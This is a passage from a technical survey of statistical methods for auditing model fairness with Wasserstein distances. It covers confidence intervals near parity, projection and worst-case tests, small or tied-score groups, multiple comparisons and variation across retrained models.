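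The hybrid has a weaker guarantee. For any fixed pair of distributions, its coverage is at least 95% once the samples are large enough, but how large depends on the pair. Manole and colleagues point out that no useful test can detect discrete scores reliably across all distributions. In practice, the risk is a scorecard whose ties someone has broken with tiny random numbers, because the check for discrete scores doesn't flag it. Manole and colleagues say that an upper limit on the density, which rules out tight clusters of scores, would restore uniform coverage.

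### Squaring a band and widening the normal interval

Economists face the same estimation problem as a fairness auditor comparing two groups when a policy applies only above a cut-off, such as a grant for students with high enough test scores. Schindl and Wasserman measure the policy's effect by the W_2 distance between the outcomes of people just below and just above the cut-off, and they propose two deliberately conservative intervals for W_2². Both rest on large-sample theory, so neither has a guarantee at every sample size. This section includes them because they are meant to remain valid however close the groups are.

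The first method starts from a single band around the gap between the two quantile functions. A bootstrap sets the band's width so that the band contains the whole gap curve with 95% probability. At each rank, the analyst finds the smallest and largest squares of the values in the band. The analyst then averages the smallest squares over the ranks, and does the same for the largest. If the band at some rank runs from 0.02 to 0.08, the squares run from 0.0004 to 0.0064. If it runs from −0.01 to 0.05, they run from 0 to 0.0025, because the band includes zero. The method needs bounded outcomes with a density that stays above some positive value, which rules out ties and empty stretches within the range of outcomes.

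The second follows Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, who wanted an interval for how much a prediction worsens without a particular input. That quantity is an average square, so its estimate also changes behaviour near zero. Their remedy is to enlarge the standard error. For two groups of n people, the interval for W_2² becomes

plug-in W_2² ± z × √(se² + c²/n),

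where se is the usual standard error and c is a constant. Schindl and Wasserman suggest the variance of the outcome for c. The added c²/n is inside the square root, so the half-width never falls below zc/√n.

The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality. If the interval misses, the error must exceed zc/√n, and the probability of that is at most

n × (bias² + variance)/(z²c²).

At parity, smooth scores give a bias of order 1/n and a variance of order 1/n², so the bound shrinks to zero. For uniform scores, with c equal to their variance of 1/12, the bound is about 7.5/n, so coverage is at least 99% with 1,000 people per group. With tied scores, the squared bias and the variance at parity are both of order 1/n, so the bound doesn't shrink and the proof fails, although the interval may still perform well.

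Any positive c satisfies the theory, but a very small c barely changes the normal interval at realistic sample sizes, and a large one makes it needlessly long. The extra length persists in large samples because se² is also of order 1/n when the groups differ. At any sample size, the interval is about 12% longer than the normal one for uniform scores that differ by a shift of 0.20, and more than twice as long for a shift of 0.05.

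Verdinelli and Wasserman describe two earlier remedies. One adds random noise to the estimate, and the other estimates two parts of the quantity on separate halves of the data. Both also lengthen the interval by an amount of order n^(−1/2). *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) gives a one-sided version whose upper limit is the estimate + z × se + c/√n. An upper limit is enough for an auditor who only wants to certify a model.

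Schindl and Wasserman compared their two intervals in 10,000 simulated datasets per setting, with roughly 185 to 47,300 people on each side of the cut-off. In the smaller samples, the widened interval was about a tenth as long as the squared band. The difference narrowed as the samples grew but did not disappear. The squared band's coverage was always above 95%, while the widened interval's came close to 95% in large samples. Schindl and Wasserman attribute the band's length partly to unstable density estimates, and a single badly estimated quantile can widen the whole band.

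These simulations favour the widened interval, but none was run at or near parity, the case the interval was designed for and the one an auditor of an adjusted model would face. In the three settings, the treatment shifted the outcome by half a standard deviation, doubled its standard deviation, or changed both the location and the spread of a skewed outcome.

### Whether the problem is already solved

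Schindl and Wasserman say that no one has yet constructed an interval for a quantity like W_2² that has uniformly correct coverage and the best length both at zero and away from it. The best length is of order 1/n at zero and n^(−1/2) elsewhere. Manole and colleagues showed in 2020 that their interval adapts to how far apart the groups are. Larry Wasserman co-wrote both papers, as well as the 2021 paper that first called the problem unsolved, so it would be surprising if the two papers plainly contradicted each other.

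The lengths don't conflict, because Manole and colleagues measure the length for W_2, and Schindl and Wasserman for W_2². At parity with smooth scores, an interval for W_2 from 0 to 0.09 becomes one for W_2² from 0 to 0.0081. If the first has a length of order n^(−1/2), the second has a length of order 1/n. Away from parity, an interval of D ± h for W_2 becomes one of length 4Dh for W_2², which is of order n^(−1/2) if h is. The band interval of Manole and colleagues and the squared band of Schindl and Wasserman therefore have the best order of length in either case when J_p is finite.

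At parity, the widened interval shrinks more slowly than the band interval as the sample grows. Its length for W_2² is of order n^(−1/2), so its upper end for W_2 is of order n^(−1/4). For a fair model with uniform scores, that upper end is about 0.07 with 1,000 people per group and 0.023 with 100,000. The band interval's upper end falls from 0.092 to 0.009 over the same range.

Verdinelli and Wasserman require coverage to approach exactly 95%, even if the true distance changes as the sample grows. No method achieves this yet, but the problem has a solution for smooth scores if coverage only has to be at least 95%. Manole and colleagues guarantee at least 95%, though their interval usually covers the true distance far more often.

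The earlier example from Verdinelli and Wasserman, the square of a normal mean, is easier than the general problem. If the standard deviation is known, the distribution of the squared sample average depends on the true mean only through the mean's square. An analyst can therefore test every candidate value of the square and keep those the test does not reject. The resulting interval is occasionally empty, but it has exactly 95% coverage for every mean, and its length is of the best possible order.

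This doesn't work for a Wasserstein distance, because the error depends on the whole gap curve and not only on the distance. For example, W_2 is 0.05 both when the gap is 0.05 at every rank and when it is 0.10 in the top quarter of ranks and zero below. If the sampling errors at each rank are those of uniform scores, the main random term in the estimate, 2∫g·e in the earlier notation, has a standard deviation more than twice as large in the first case. The estimated curve is accurate enough to correct for this far from parity, but near parity it is mostly noise.

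An auditor who certifies models does not need exact coverage, since coverage above 95% errs on the side of caution. But the extra coverage reduces power. With 1,000 people per group and uniform scores, the plug-in W_2 of a perfectly fair model is typically about 0.02, while the upper end of the band interval is at least 0.09.

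## Testing how far the data are from a fair distribution

Most of the intervals in the previous three sections are for the distance between two groups' scores. Some researchers think an auditor should instead infer how little the data would have to change for the model to count as fair. If a tiny change is enough, the apparent unfairness may be due to chance. *A Statistical Test for Probabilistic Fairness* (Taskesen, Blanchet and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a test for logistic regression.

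The test uses the Wasserstein distance from the observed sample of people, each with their inputs, group and true outcome, to the nearest distribution of people under which the same model would be fair, rather than the distance between groups. In the eight-person example, a lender with a cut-off of 0.35 approves three people from A and two from B. Moving the person in B with a score of 0.3 up past the cut-off, a distance of 0.05, would close the gap. Averaged over eight people, the change is about 0.006, while W_1 between the groups is 0.075. With a cut-off of 0.5, the approval rates are already equal, so the distance to the nearest fair distribution is zero, but W_1 is still 0.075.

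### The projection for a logistic classifier

Taskesen and colleagues test a version of equal opportunity, the half of equalized odds that concerns people with the favourable outcome, such as those who repaid a loan. Their version requires that, among these people, the two groups have the same average score.

1. Define the fair set, which contains every distribution of people under which the two averages are equal.
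2. Set the cost of moving a person from inputs x to inputs x′ at the squared distance ‖x − x′‖². Changing a person's group or outcome costs infinitely much, so no plan does it.
3. Find R, the smallest average cost of turning the sample into a distribution in the fair set. This nearest fair distribution is the projection of the sample.
4. Multiply R by the number of people N, and reject fairness if the result exceeds a threshold.

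Step 3 looks like a search through infinitely many distributions, but duality reduces it to a search for one number γ:

R = max over γ of (1/N) Σ_i min over x of [‖x − x_i‖² + γλ_i h(x)].

The sum runs over the people who repaid, and h(x) is the model's score. For someone in group A, λ_i is 1 divided by the share of the sample that belongs to A and repaid. For someone in B, it is minus the corresponding number. The variable γ is a weight on scores. When γ is positive, the optimization favors lower scores for people in A and higher scores for people in B, and each person's best move can be found separately. With ordinary Euclidean distance, that move is along the direction in which the score changes fastest, so a computer only has to search along a line for each person.

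The threshold comes from the behaviour of R when the model is fair and the gap in the sample is small. Let G be that gap, the difference between the two average scores. Let s_i be the steepness of the score at person i's inputs, which for logistic regression is h(x_i)(1 − h(x_i)) times the length of the coefficient vector. Moving person i a short distance d_i in the right direction narrows the gap by |λ_i|s_i d_i/N. The cheapest way to close the gap is to move each person in proportion to |λ_i|s_i, which costs

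R ≈ G²/T,

where T is the sum of (λ_i s_i)² over the people who repaid, divided by N. Under fairness, √N × G is nearly normal with mean zero and some variance σ², so N × R behaves like θ = σ²/T times a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom. Taskesen and colleagues estimate θ from the sample and reject fairness at the 5% level if N × R exceeds 3.84 times the estimate.

When we substitute the approximation into this rule, T appears on both sides and cancels, leaving |G| > 1.96σ̂/√N. In large samples, the projection test is therefore almost the same as the textbook test for a difference between two averages, and the cost of moving people hardly affects the result.

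The simulations used a fair classifier with two inputs and 2,000 datasets per setting. A test at the 5% level wrongly rejected fairness in 0.7% of datasets with 100 people, 4.3% with 500 and 4.1% with 1,000. The test is therefore too cautious in small samples, where it would also miss many unfair models.

Taskesen and colleagues tested logistic regressions on the violent reoffending cases in a COMPAS dataset of 6,172 defendants, with race as the protected attribute. They trained on 70% of the data, tested on the rest, and varied the strength of regularization, a penalty that shrinks the model's coefficients. The test rejected fairness for a wide range of penalties. It stopped rejecting only at strong penalties, where the model was less accurate.

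### Yes/no decisions and several criteria

Equal average scores do not guarantee equal approval rates. In *Testing Group Fairness via Optimal Transport Projections*, Si, Murthy and colleagues (2021) project the data onto the set of distributions under which the decisions, rather than the average scores, are fair. Their method covers demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, and can handle several groups or protected attributes at once.

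A decision changes only when a person crosses the cut-off, so the relevant quantity for each person is d_i, the distance to the nearest inputs that would get the opposite decision. The test chooses a share p_i between 0 and 1 of each person to move across, and minimizes

(1/N) Σ_i p_i d_i

subject to every fairness criterion holding afterwards. This is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. With a single criterion, sorting is enough. The algorithm ranks people by how much their crossing would narrow the gap per unit of distance, then moves them in that order until the gap closes.

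When the model is fair, the minimum again shrinks like 1/N, here because about √N people near the cut-off each move a distance of order 1/√N. In the test for average scores, everyone moves a little. The threshold depends on how densely people cluster around the cut-off, which Si and colleagues estimate by smoothing the data. In simulations with a fair model, a test at the 5% level wrongly rejected fairness in 22.6% of samples of 30 people, 5.4% of samples of 100, and between 4.3% and 4.6% of samples of 500 to 2,000.

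They also compared an ordinary support vector machine, a type of classifier, with one that Donini and colleagues designed to satisfy equal opportunity. They split each dataset at random 1,000 times, each time training on 70% of the data and testing on the other 30%. The table shows how often two tests of equal opportunity rejected fairness at the 5% level. Welch's test is a standard test for a difference between two averages.

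| Dataset (people) | Ordinary model, projection | Ordinary model, Welch | Fair model, projection | Fair model, Welch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia (452) | 68.4% | 76.1% | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| COMPAS (5,278) | 100% | 100% | 16.6% | 16.1% |
| Drug use (1,885) | 30.1% | 35.5% | 21.6% | 23.0% |

The two tests give similar results, as expected, because the cancellation described above also applies to this test when there is one criterion. The fall from 100% to about 17% on COMPAS, with almost 1,600 people in each test set, is good evidence that the method of Donini and colleagues reduces unfairness. The lower rates on the other datasets are harder to interpret. The Arrhythmia test sets, for example, have only about 136 people, so the test may miss some unfair models.

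The projection test is more useful with several criteria, for which Welch's test does not work. For equalized odds, it rejected the ordinary model in 75.1%, 100% and 30.5% of splits, in the order of the table, and the fairer model in 13.7%, 21.7% and 17.2%. The transport cost no longer cancels out here, so a gap counts for more if few of the people who could close it are near the cut-off, because the others have to move further.

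On COMPAS, strong regularization barely reduced this test's statistic, and the test still rejected. Si and colleagues attribute the contrast with the earlier result to shrinkage, but shrinkage can explain it only in part. If a penalty shrinks all coefficients by a factor of 100, scores of 0.9 and 0.2 become about 0.505 and 0.497. The gap in scores almost vanishes, but the decisions at a cut-off of 0.5 stay the same. However, the standard error of the gap shrinks too, so the test on average scores should still reject. Regularization probably also changed the relative weights of the inputs.

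### Regression models

Li, Park and Dao Duc (2025), in *Wasserstein Projection Distance for Fairness Testing of Regression Models*, extend the approach to predictions of quantities such as grades or prices. Their criteria compare averages, either of the predictions or of the prediction errors. For a linear model and equal average predictions, the projection has an exact formula:

R = G² / (‖ρ‖²(1/p_A + 1/p_B)),

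where G is the gap in average predictions, ρ the coefficient vector, and p_A and p_B the groups' shares of the sample. Suppose a model adds $2,000 to the predicted salary per year of experience, and the average predictions for two equally large groups differ by $4,000. The cheapest repair gives everyone in the lower group one more year of experience and takes one year from everyone in the other, so R is 1.

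Li and colleagues compared their projection test with a permutation test on simulated samples of 40 to 160 people, with 100 repetitions per setting. The projection test had more power above about 90 people, while the permutation test did slightly better for small differences. The projection test also had higher specificity, meaning it cleared fair models more often. This is not clearly an advantage, because a valid 5% test should clear 95% of fair models, and one that clears more is too cautious.

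One formula in the paper could make the test reject too rarely. For linear models, Li and colleagues give a simplified θ that uses the squares of the predictions, while their general theorem implies squared deviations from the average prediction. The two agree only if the average prediction is zero. For grades with a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2, the simplified θ would be 37 times too large, and the test would hardly ever reject. Using θ from the theorem avoids this error.

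They applied the test to data on 649 Portuguese secondary school students, using six regression models to predict grades from 0 to 20 in each of two subjects. None of the models for mathematics showed a significant difference between girls and boys (P values from 0.08 to 0.72), but all six models for Portuguese did (P values of 0.03 or less). In five of those six, girls' average predictions were 0.25 to 0.38 points higher than boys'. In the sixth, a lasso regression, they were 0.07 points lower (P = 0.01). That difference is negligible on a 20-point scale, yet its P value is lower than that for a linear regression with a difference of 0.38 (P = 0.02).

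### Who moves, and what the cost determines

The projection shows whose data would have to change. Taskesen and colleagues call it the most favourable distribution and illustrate it with 28 simulated people. Only those with the favourable outcome move, and the two groups move in opposite directions. People with scores near 0.5 and members of the smaller group move furthest when the gap is small. For yes/no decisions, the projection picks out borderline cases, such as the person in B with a score of 0.3, whose files an auditor could check.

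The projection is less informative about why the groups differ. Li and colleagues used it to explain why predicted house prices differ between polluted and cleaner parts of Boston, in data on 506 areas. They reported a P value of 0 for the difference and ranked the inputs by how much each contributed to closing it. The share of lower-status residents ranked first. But in a linear model, the smallest move that closes the gap is proportional to the coefficients, so an input's contribution is proportional to its squared coefficient. The ranking would be the same if the polluted and cleaner areas differed in other inputs, provided the coefficients stayed the same. An input with the same distribution in both kinds of area could even rank first. Measuring an input in different units can also change the ranking, because it changes the coefficient.

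The size of the distance also doesn't show how severe the unfairness is. Suppose again that everyone in A scores 0.50, everyone in B scores 0.51, and the cut-off is 0.505. If the groups are equally large, moving everyone in A by 0.005 closes a gap of 100 percentage points with an average move of 0.0025 across both groups. In the eight-person example, closing a gap of only 25 points takes an average move of 0.006. In the salary example, measuring experience in months instead of years raises R from 1 to 144. The threshold rises by the same factor, so the test result doesn't change, but R has no meaning without its units.

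Taskesen and colleagues do not recommend a particular transport cost, but they say that nobody should tune it to get a favourable result. They also warn against treating a pass as a certificate of fairness. Their null hypothesis is exact fairness, so a model can pass without evidence that the groups are close, which the tolerance test on the distance between groups requires.

Si and colleagues allow a tolerance ε, but their null hypothesis is that the gap in approval rates is at most ε, so rejecting it is evidence of a larger gap. An auditor could find a lower limit for the gap by testing many values of ε. The test gives no upper limit, which certification requires, and no interval for the Wasserstein distance between the groups' scores.

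### Fairness with a minimum utility

A policy can be fair and still do little good, for example by treating nobody. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Utility Trade-off via Wasserstein Projection*, therefore test fairness and utility together. A person in group a with characteristics x receives the treatment, such as a particular offer, with probability π_a(x). The null hypothesis is that W_1 between the two groups' treatment probabilities is at most ε and that the policy's expected utility is at least r. The test statistic is the number of people times the smallest average squared distance that their characteristics must move to meet both requirements. Its exact limiting distribution is not available, so Chen and colleagues derive a larger variable and take the threshold from that. This makes the test conservative, and a rejection does not show which requirement failed.

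Their calculation replaces W_1 with the average of |π_1(X) − π_0(X)|, where X is a random person's characteristics. The two are equal if both rules rank people in the same order, but can differ otherwise. For example, if X is uniform between 0 and 1, π_1(x) = x and π_0(x) = 1 − x, the treatment probabilities have the same distribution, so W_1 is zero, but the average difference is 0.5. The calculation also applies both rules to the same people, so a policy that ignores group membership has π_1 = π_0 and passes automatically, even if the groups' characteristics differ so much that one group hardly ever gets the treatment. The test therefore checks for direct use of the group label rather than for demographic parity.

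In a simulated pricing problem with older and younger buyers, the statistic rose as the utility requirement r increased from 1.2 to 2.8, and fell as the tolerance increased from 0.01 to 0.05. The higher requirements are hard to interpret because, if the weights on the two groups add up to 1, as population shares do, none of the simulated policies can reach a utility of 2.0.

Chen and colleagues also tested logistic regressions on COMPAS data, with sex as the protected attribute, but they do not give the sample size. Stronger regularization somewhat reduced accuracy and, as expected, made the test more likely to accept the policy as fair, since sex is an input to the model and regularization shrinks its coefficient.

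### The worst case within a radius

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, fix a radius δ and look for the most unfair distribution within that Wasserstein distance of the data, whereas projection looks for the nearest fair distribution. A model passes if its unfairness under the worst-case distribution is within the tolerance.

Their motivation is that fairness figures from a single sample are unstable. They drew samples of 1,000 people from several datasets 10,000 times and recomputed common fairness measures each time, both with a model retrained on each sample and with a fixed model. The measures varied widely, and ordinary sampling error explains much of the variation for the fixed model. With 500 people per group and approval rates of 50%, the gap in approval rates has a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points. If the criterion concerns only 100 people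 in each group, as equalized odds may, the standard deviation is 7.1 points. A confidence interval would also reveal this variation, so the experiment alone is not a reason to prefer worst-case audits.

In the eight-person example, the approval rates are equal at a cut-off of 0.5. To audit it, suppose each score can move by at most δ. If δ = 0.05, nobody can cross the cut-off, so the worst-case gap is zero. If δ = 0.12, the person in A at 0.4 can rise above the cut-off and the person in B at 0.6 can fall below it, so the worst-case gap is 50 percentage points.

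In general, the radius limits the average of the q-th power of the distances moved, and the limit on each person's move is the case q = ∞. As in the projection tests, nobody may change group or outcome. Duality again makes the search manageable. For any quantity ψ that depends on one person at a time, and finite q, the largest possible average within the radius is

min over λ ≥ 0 of λδ^q + average over people z of max over z′ of [ψ(z′) − λc(z, z′)^q],

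where c is the distance between two people. Here λ is the price of moving, and a person crosses the cut-off only if the added unfairness is worth more than the price. Ehyaei and colleagues build an algorithm on this formula, and report that the worst-case measure is stable under changes in the data across standard benchmarks and classifiers. Their theory requires that the score not be flat near the cut-off and that people not pile up there.

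The result depends heavily on the choice of q. Suppose that two equally large groups have uniform scores, the cut-off is 0.5, and the cost is the distance in score. With a radius of 0.01 and q = ∞, the worst-case gap is 2 percentage points, because 1% of each group can cross the cut-off in opposite directions. With q = 1, the radius limits only the average move, so the worst case moves the 14% of each group closest to the cut-off on one side, and the gap is 28 points. A certificate is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditor also reports q and the cost.

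If the radius is large enough for the ball around the data to contain the population with 95% probability, the worst-case gap is a valid upper confidence limit for the population's gap. But this limit can be far too high. With 1,000 people per group, the DKW inequality gives a radius of 0.047 for q = 1, and the upper limit for uniform scores is 61 percentage points above the observed gap, compared with about 4 points using the normal approximation for a difference between two approval rates. Ehyaei and colleagues prove finite-sample guarantees for choosing the radius, but a stronger reason to use their audit is that next year's applicants may differ from this year's. A worst-case bound covers such a change if it stays within the radius, while a confidence interval computed from this year's sample does not account for it.

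## Which interval to use near parity, in small groups, with tied scores and for trained models

The intervals in the last three sections can differ in length by a factor of four on the same data. Which one an auditor should use depends on the group sizes, the shape of the score distributions and the decision at stake.

### The intervals on one example

Suppose A's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, and B's between 0.1 and 1. B's scores are 0.1 higher at every rank, so W_1 and W_2 are both 0.1 and W_2² is 0.01. Assume also that each sample has exactly its group's quantile function, so that sampling noise doesn't affect the comparison of the methods.

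The normal interval of del Barrio and colleagues uses the variance of the Kantorovich potential, which here has slope 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. The scores in each group have variance 0.9²/12 = 0.0675, so the potential has variance 0.2² × 0.0675 = 0.0027 in each group. With 1,000 people per group, the standard error of the plug-in W_2² is √(2 × 0.0027/1,000) ≈ 0.0023. The 95% interval for W_2² is 0.01 ± 0.0046, or 0.0054 to 0.0146. Taking square roots gives an interval of 0.074 to 0.121 for W_2.

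The simplest distribution-free interval adds the two DKW bounds. Each is √(log(80)/2,000) ≈ 0.047, so the interval for W_1 is 0.1 ± 0.094, or 0.006 to 0.194. The table also includes the other methods. The widened interval uses the variance of the scores as the constant c. The table shows negative lower limits as 0.

| Method | 1,000 per group | 100 per group |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, W_1 | 0.077 to 0.123 | 0.028 to 0.172 |
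| Normal, W_2 | 0.074 to 0.121 | 0 to 0.156 |
| Widened normal, W_2 | 0.062 to 0.127 | 0 to 0.172 |
| Two DKW bounds, W_1 | 0.006 to 0.194 | 0 to 0.396 |
| Quantile bands, W_1 | 0.014 to 0.182 | 0 to 0.347 |
| Quantile bands, W_2 | 0.015 to 0.182 | 0 to 0.349 |

With 1,000 people per group, a bootstrap interval would be close to the normal one, because the scores are continuous and the groups clearly differ. The hybrid interval of Manole and colleagues would nearly always be that bootstrap interval. With 100 per group, the bands usually contain zero, so the hybrid would usually run from 0 to about 0.35.

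With 100 people per group, a normal interval centred on the true W_2² of 0.01 is 0.01 ± 0.0144, so its lower end is −0.0044. The estimate is biased upward by 0.81/300 = 0.0027, more than a quarter of the true value, so a typical interval is centred on 0.0127 and runs from −0.0017 to 0.0271. The bias is only 0.37 standard errors, so on its own it would lower the coverage from 95% to about 93%.

At this sample size, the interval for W_1 excludes zero but the interval for W_2² includes it because of the squaring, although both describe the same shift. Dividing the standard error of W_2² by 2 × W_2 gives the standard error of W_2, and the interval for W_2 is then 0.1 ± 0.072, the same as for W_1. A lower end of zero for W_2² is therefore weak evidence that the groups might be alike.

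The distribution-free guarantee requires a much larger sample here. To show that the distance is below 0.15, an auditor needs about 210 people per group with the normal interval for W_1 and about 2,800 with the bands.

### Whether coverage has to hold at parity

A successfully corrected model is at or near parity, where the normal interval and the bootstrap are least reliable. How much this matters depends on what the auditor wants to conclude.

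At exact parity the true distance is zero, so an interval can miss it only if its lower end is above zero, which would falsely indicate a disparity. An auditor can instead use a permutation test, which keeps the rate of this error at or below the chosen level for any sample size and any pattern of ties.

Slightly away from parity, the interval's upper end can be too low. If the true distance is 0.02 and the interval ends at 0.015, the interval is wrong, but an auditor with a tolerance of 0.05 still reaches the right decision. A false certificate is possible only when the true distance is at or above the tolerance, so for a pass/fail decision the interval's reliability matters most at those distances. An auditor who publishes the interval also needs it to be reliable at smaller distances, since a reader may have a smaller tolerance.

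The ratio of the tolerance to the sampling noise is therefore a useful guide. The noise here is the standard deviation of the gap between the two sample means, which is 0.41/√n for scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. In del Barrio and colleagues' simulations, the 5% test for p = 2 wrongly certified 7.4% of models when the tolerance was 5 times the noise and 5.0% when it was 16 times the noise. The error was smaller for W_1, whose standard error does not shrink in proportion to the estimated distance.

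The next table shows how many people each group must have for the normal interval to reach the ratio of 5, and how many for a typical fair model with uniform scores to pass under two more cautious methods.

| Tolerance | Normal, ratio of 5 | Widened normal, W_2 | Two DKW bounds, W_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 420 | 350 | 1,200 |
| 0.05 | 1,700 | 4,600 | 4,600 |
| 0.02 | 10,400 | 170,000 | 29,000 |

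The widened interval is useful only for loose tolerances, because its upper end for W_2 shrinks slowly, like n^(−1/4). With a tolerance of 0.05, the choice of interval affects the outcome mainly when each group has between about 1,700 and 4,600 people. Above that range, a fair model usually passes even under the distribution-free interval, so an auditor has little reason to use one with a weaker guarantee. Within it, an auditor has to accept an approximate guarantee or collect more data.

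The evidence for the ratio of 5 is thin. It comes from simulations that shift one group's scores by a constant, and these do not cover disparities at only some ranks. Corrections that remove small gaps and leave large ones, such as the W_1 rule of Wang and colleagues, leave disparities of that kind.

### Small groups

Groups become small when an auditor combines attributes. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* reports that in the Adult data, some groups defined by race and gender have fewer than 50 people, and many defined by race and ten-year age band have only one. In the COMPAS data analysed in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (Panero, Wit and Scutari, 2026), the smallest groups defined by race and sex have two people. For a group of two, the DKW bound exceeds 1, so the distribution-free interval includes every distance that the larger group's scores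 allow.

A fixed threshold such as the four-fifths rule treats groups of all sizes alike. Ferrara argues that it produces false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), part of Ferrara's thesis, instead proposes testing whether groups have equal rates of favourable decisions with a method that depends on group size. Large groups get a Wald test, which divides the gap in rates by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. Small groups get a Bayesian test, which updates a prior distribution over the possible rates with the observed counts, then draws random rates from the updated distribution to form a credible interval.

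The approach also gives a smallest detectable disparity for each group size. Ferrara describes a "no-power zone" below it, where the data are insufficient to reject fairness. The same calculation works for scores. Suppose a small group's scores are shifted by a constant from those of a much larger group, and both are spread evenly over a range of length 1. A 5% test of the difference in means has 80% power when the shift is about 2.8 standard errors. This shift is 0.15 with 30 people in the small group, 0.08 with 100 and 0.026 with 1,000. If the tolerance is 0.05 and the group has 30 people, no test will reliably detect a disparity of twice the tolerance.

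Extending the Bayesian method from decisions to Wasserstein distances would raise two problems. A distance computed from randomly drawn score distributions is almost never exactly zero, so the interval would nearly always exclude parity, as the percentile bootstrap interval does. The prior would also have the most influence in the smallest groups. With eleven possible scores, a common uniform prior carries the same weight as eleven observations, which is more than the data in a group of ten people.

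It is better to report a wide interval for a small group, and say that the sample is too small to settle the question, than to drop the group or merge it with a larger one. Measuring demographic parity doesn't require outcome data, so an auditor with access to the model can often enlarge the sample easily by scoring more members of the group. These must be real members, because invented profiles may not follow the group's distribution.

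### Tied and coarse scores

Both distribution-free methods allow ties, but an auditor can often get a shorter interval with a method that uses them. For a 0/1 score, the auditor can compute the textbook interval for the signed difference between the two groups' shares of 1s, then take absolute values to get an interval for W_1. An interval from −0.02 to 0.07 for the difference becomes 0 to 0.07 for W_1. Whenever the original interval contains the true difference, the new one contains its absolute value, so coverage is still at least 95%.

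For a scorecard with a few possible values, W_1 is the sum over cut-offs of the absolute gap in approval rates times the step to the next score. Eleven equally common scores from 0 to 1, spaced 0.1 apart, give ten cut-offs. The auditor computes a 99.5% interval for each gap and converts it to an interval for the absolute gap. Adding the lower ends and the upper ends separately, then multiplying each sum by 0.1, gives the interval for W_1. All ten intervals contain their true gaps with probability at least 95%. With 1,000 people per group and two samples that happen to match, the upper end is 0.053, compared with 0.094 for the bands. The method uses the normal approximation for shares, so it needs a reasonable number of people on each side of every cut-off.

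W_2 adds little to W_1 for such scorecards. If all steps have length d and nobody has to move more than one step, W_2² is exactly d × W_1. Sommerfeld and Munk note that W_1 converges faster for scores with finitely many values, but in their experiments the larger quantiles of its limiting distribution often outweighed this advantage. For a single evenly spaced scorecard near parity, this trade-off doesn't affect the choice because each distance determines the other, and W_1 is easier to interpret.

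W_∞ is a poor choice for tied scores. Manole and colleagues point out that for 0/1 scores, the W_∞ distance between a sample and its own population does not shrink to zero as the sample grows. If the true share of 1s is 50% and the sample share is 50.1%, 0.1% of the probability has to move the whole distance from 0 to 1, so W_∞ is 1.

Ties can also be harmless. They often arise because computers store continuous scores with a fixed number of decimals. With four decimals and 1,000 people in each group, spread evenly over the range, about 50 pairs per group share a score. The hybrid interval would then always fall back on the bands. Even with six decimals, the chance of a tie in at least one of the two groups is about 63%.

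An auditor can treat scores as continuous if the step between possible scores is small compared with the sampling noise. With 1,000 people per group, this noise typically produces a W_1 of about 0.014 at parity, so a step of 0.0001 is negligible but a step of 0.1 is not. Adding tiny random numbers to the scores removes exact ties but leaves the large step, so the auditor should look at a plot of the scores and not rely on a count of exact ties.

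### Several groups

If the auditor reports the largest distance between any two groups, the upward bias grows with the number of groups. For 0/1 scores, the largest pairwise W_1 is the difference between the highest and lowest share of 1s. If the true share is 50% in every group and each group's sample has 100 people, the expected largest distance is 0.056 with two groups, 0.085 with three, 0.116 with five and 0.154 with ten. The expected average distance over all pairs stays at 0.056 for any number of groups, but the average can hide a single group that the model treats very differently.

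*De-biasing "bias" measurement* studies the same problem for the variance of a model's accuracy across groups. The observed variance is, on average, the true variance plus the average sampling variance of the groups' accuracies. With 100 groups of 50 people and a true accuracy of 80% in every group, the observed variance averages 0.8 × 0.2/50 = 0.0032, although the true variance is zero.

Resampling adds about as much noise again. The variance across groups in a bootstrap sample averages about 0.0063, so subtracting 0.0032 still leaves a positive number. In 1,000 simulations of this setting, 95% percentile intervals never contained the true value, with or without that correction. Subtracting the noise from both sampling and resampling raised the coverage to 99.7%. When the true accuracies ranged from 10% to 90%, the coverage was 15% without correction, 68% with one correction and 95% with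 both.

The paper then audits a model trained on the Adult data. The uncorrected intervals showed a disparity between racial groups, and between age groups, in the share of high earners the model correctly identified, but the corrected intervals included zero. The correction uses the formula for the variance of a share, so it does not carry over directly to a Wasserstein distance, but the doubling also occurs there. For two groups of n people whose scores follow the same uniform distribution on [0, 1], the expected W_2² is about 1/(3n) between the samples and 2/(3n) between resamples.

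Whether an auditor has to correct for the number of comparisons depends on the claim. An auditor can certify that every pair of groups is within the tolerance if each pair passes its own 5% test, with no correction. If some pair violates the tolerance, a false certificate requires that pair to pass, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring every pair to pass reduces power, since a single small group can prevent certification.

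An auditor needs a correction to claim that particular pairs differ, because each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. Five groups make ten pairs, and dividing the 5% error rate among them makes normal intervals 43% wider. Quantile bands need one band per group rather than one per pair, so they become 10% wider with five groups and 30% wider with 40. Normal intervals are still shorter where they are valid.

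*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) offers a less crude correction for averages such as approval or error rates. It bootstraps all groups together to find a single critical value, so that the lower limits on every group's disparity hold simultaneously. Rescaling the limits by group size makes them usable for a much wider range of groups but loosens them for the largest ones. As the sample grows, coverage converges to the chosen level. The method requires a bounded measure, such as an approval decision. It can therefore show which groups fall behind at a given cut-off, but it does not give an interval for a Wasserstein distance.

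### One model or a training procedure

All the intervals so far are for a fixed model applied to new people. The model also depends on chance, because it varies with which people were in the training data and the order in which the algorithm processed them. If a lender retrains every year, an interval for this year's model does not apply to next year's.

An example in Roy (2023), a summary also titled *Fairness Uncertainty Quantification*, shows why the spread matters. Two college admissions algorithms both have an average unfairness of 5%. Algorithm A produces a model with 4% unfairness half the time and 6% the other half. Algorithm B produces a model with 4% in 95% of cases and 24% in the rest. Roy prefers A because 24% is unacceptable in such an important decision. A single audit would rarely expose B's problem. An auditor who retrained B 20 times would have a 36% chance of seeing no bad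 model, and would need 59 retrainings for a 95% chance of seeing one.

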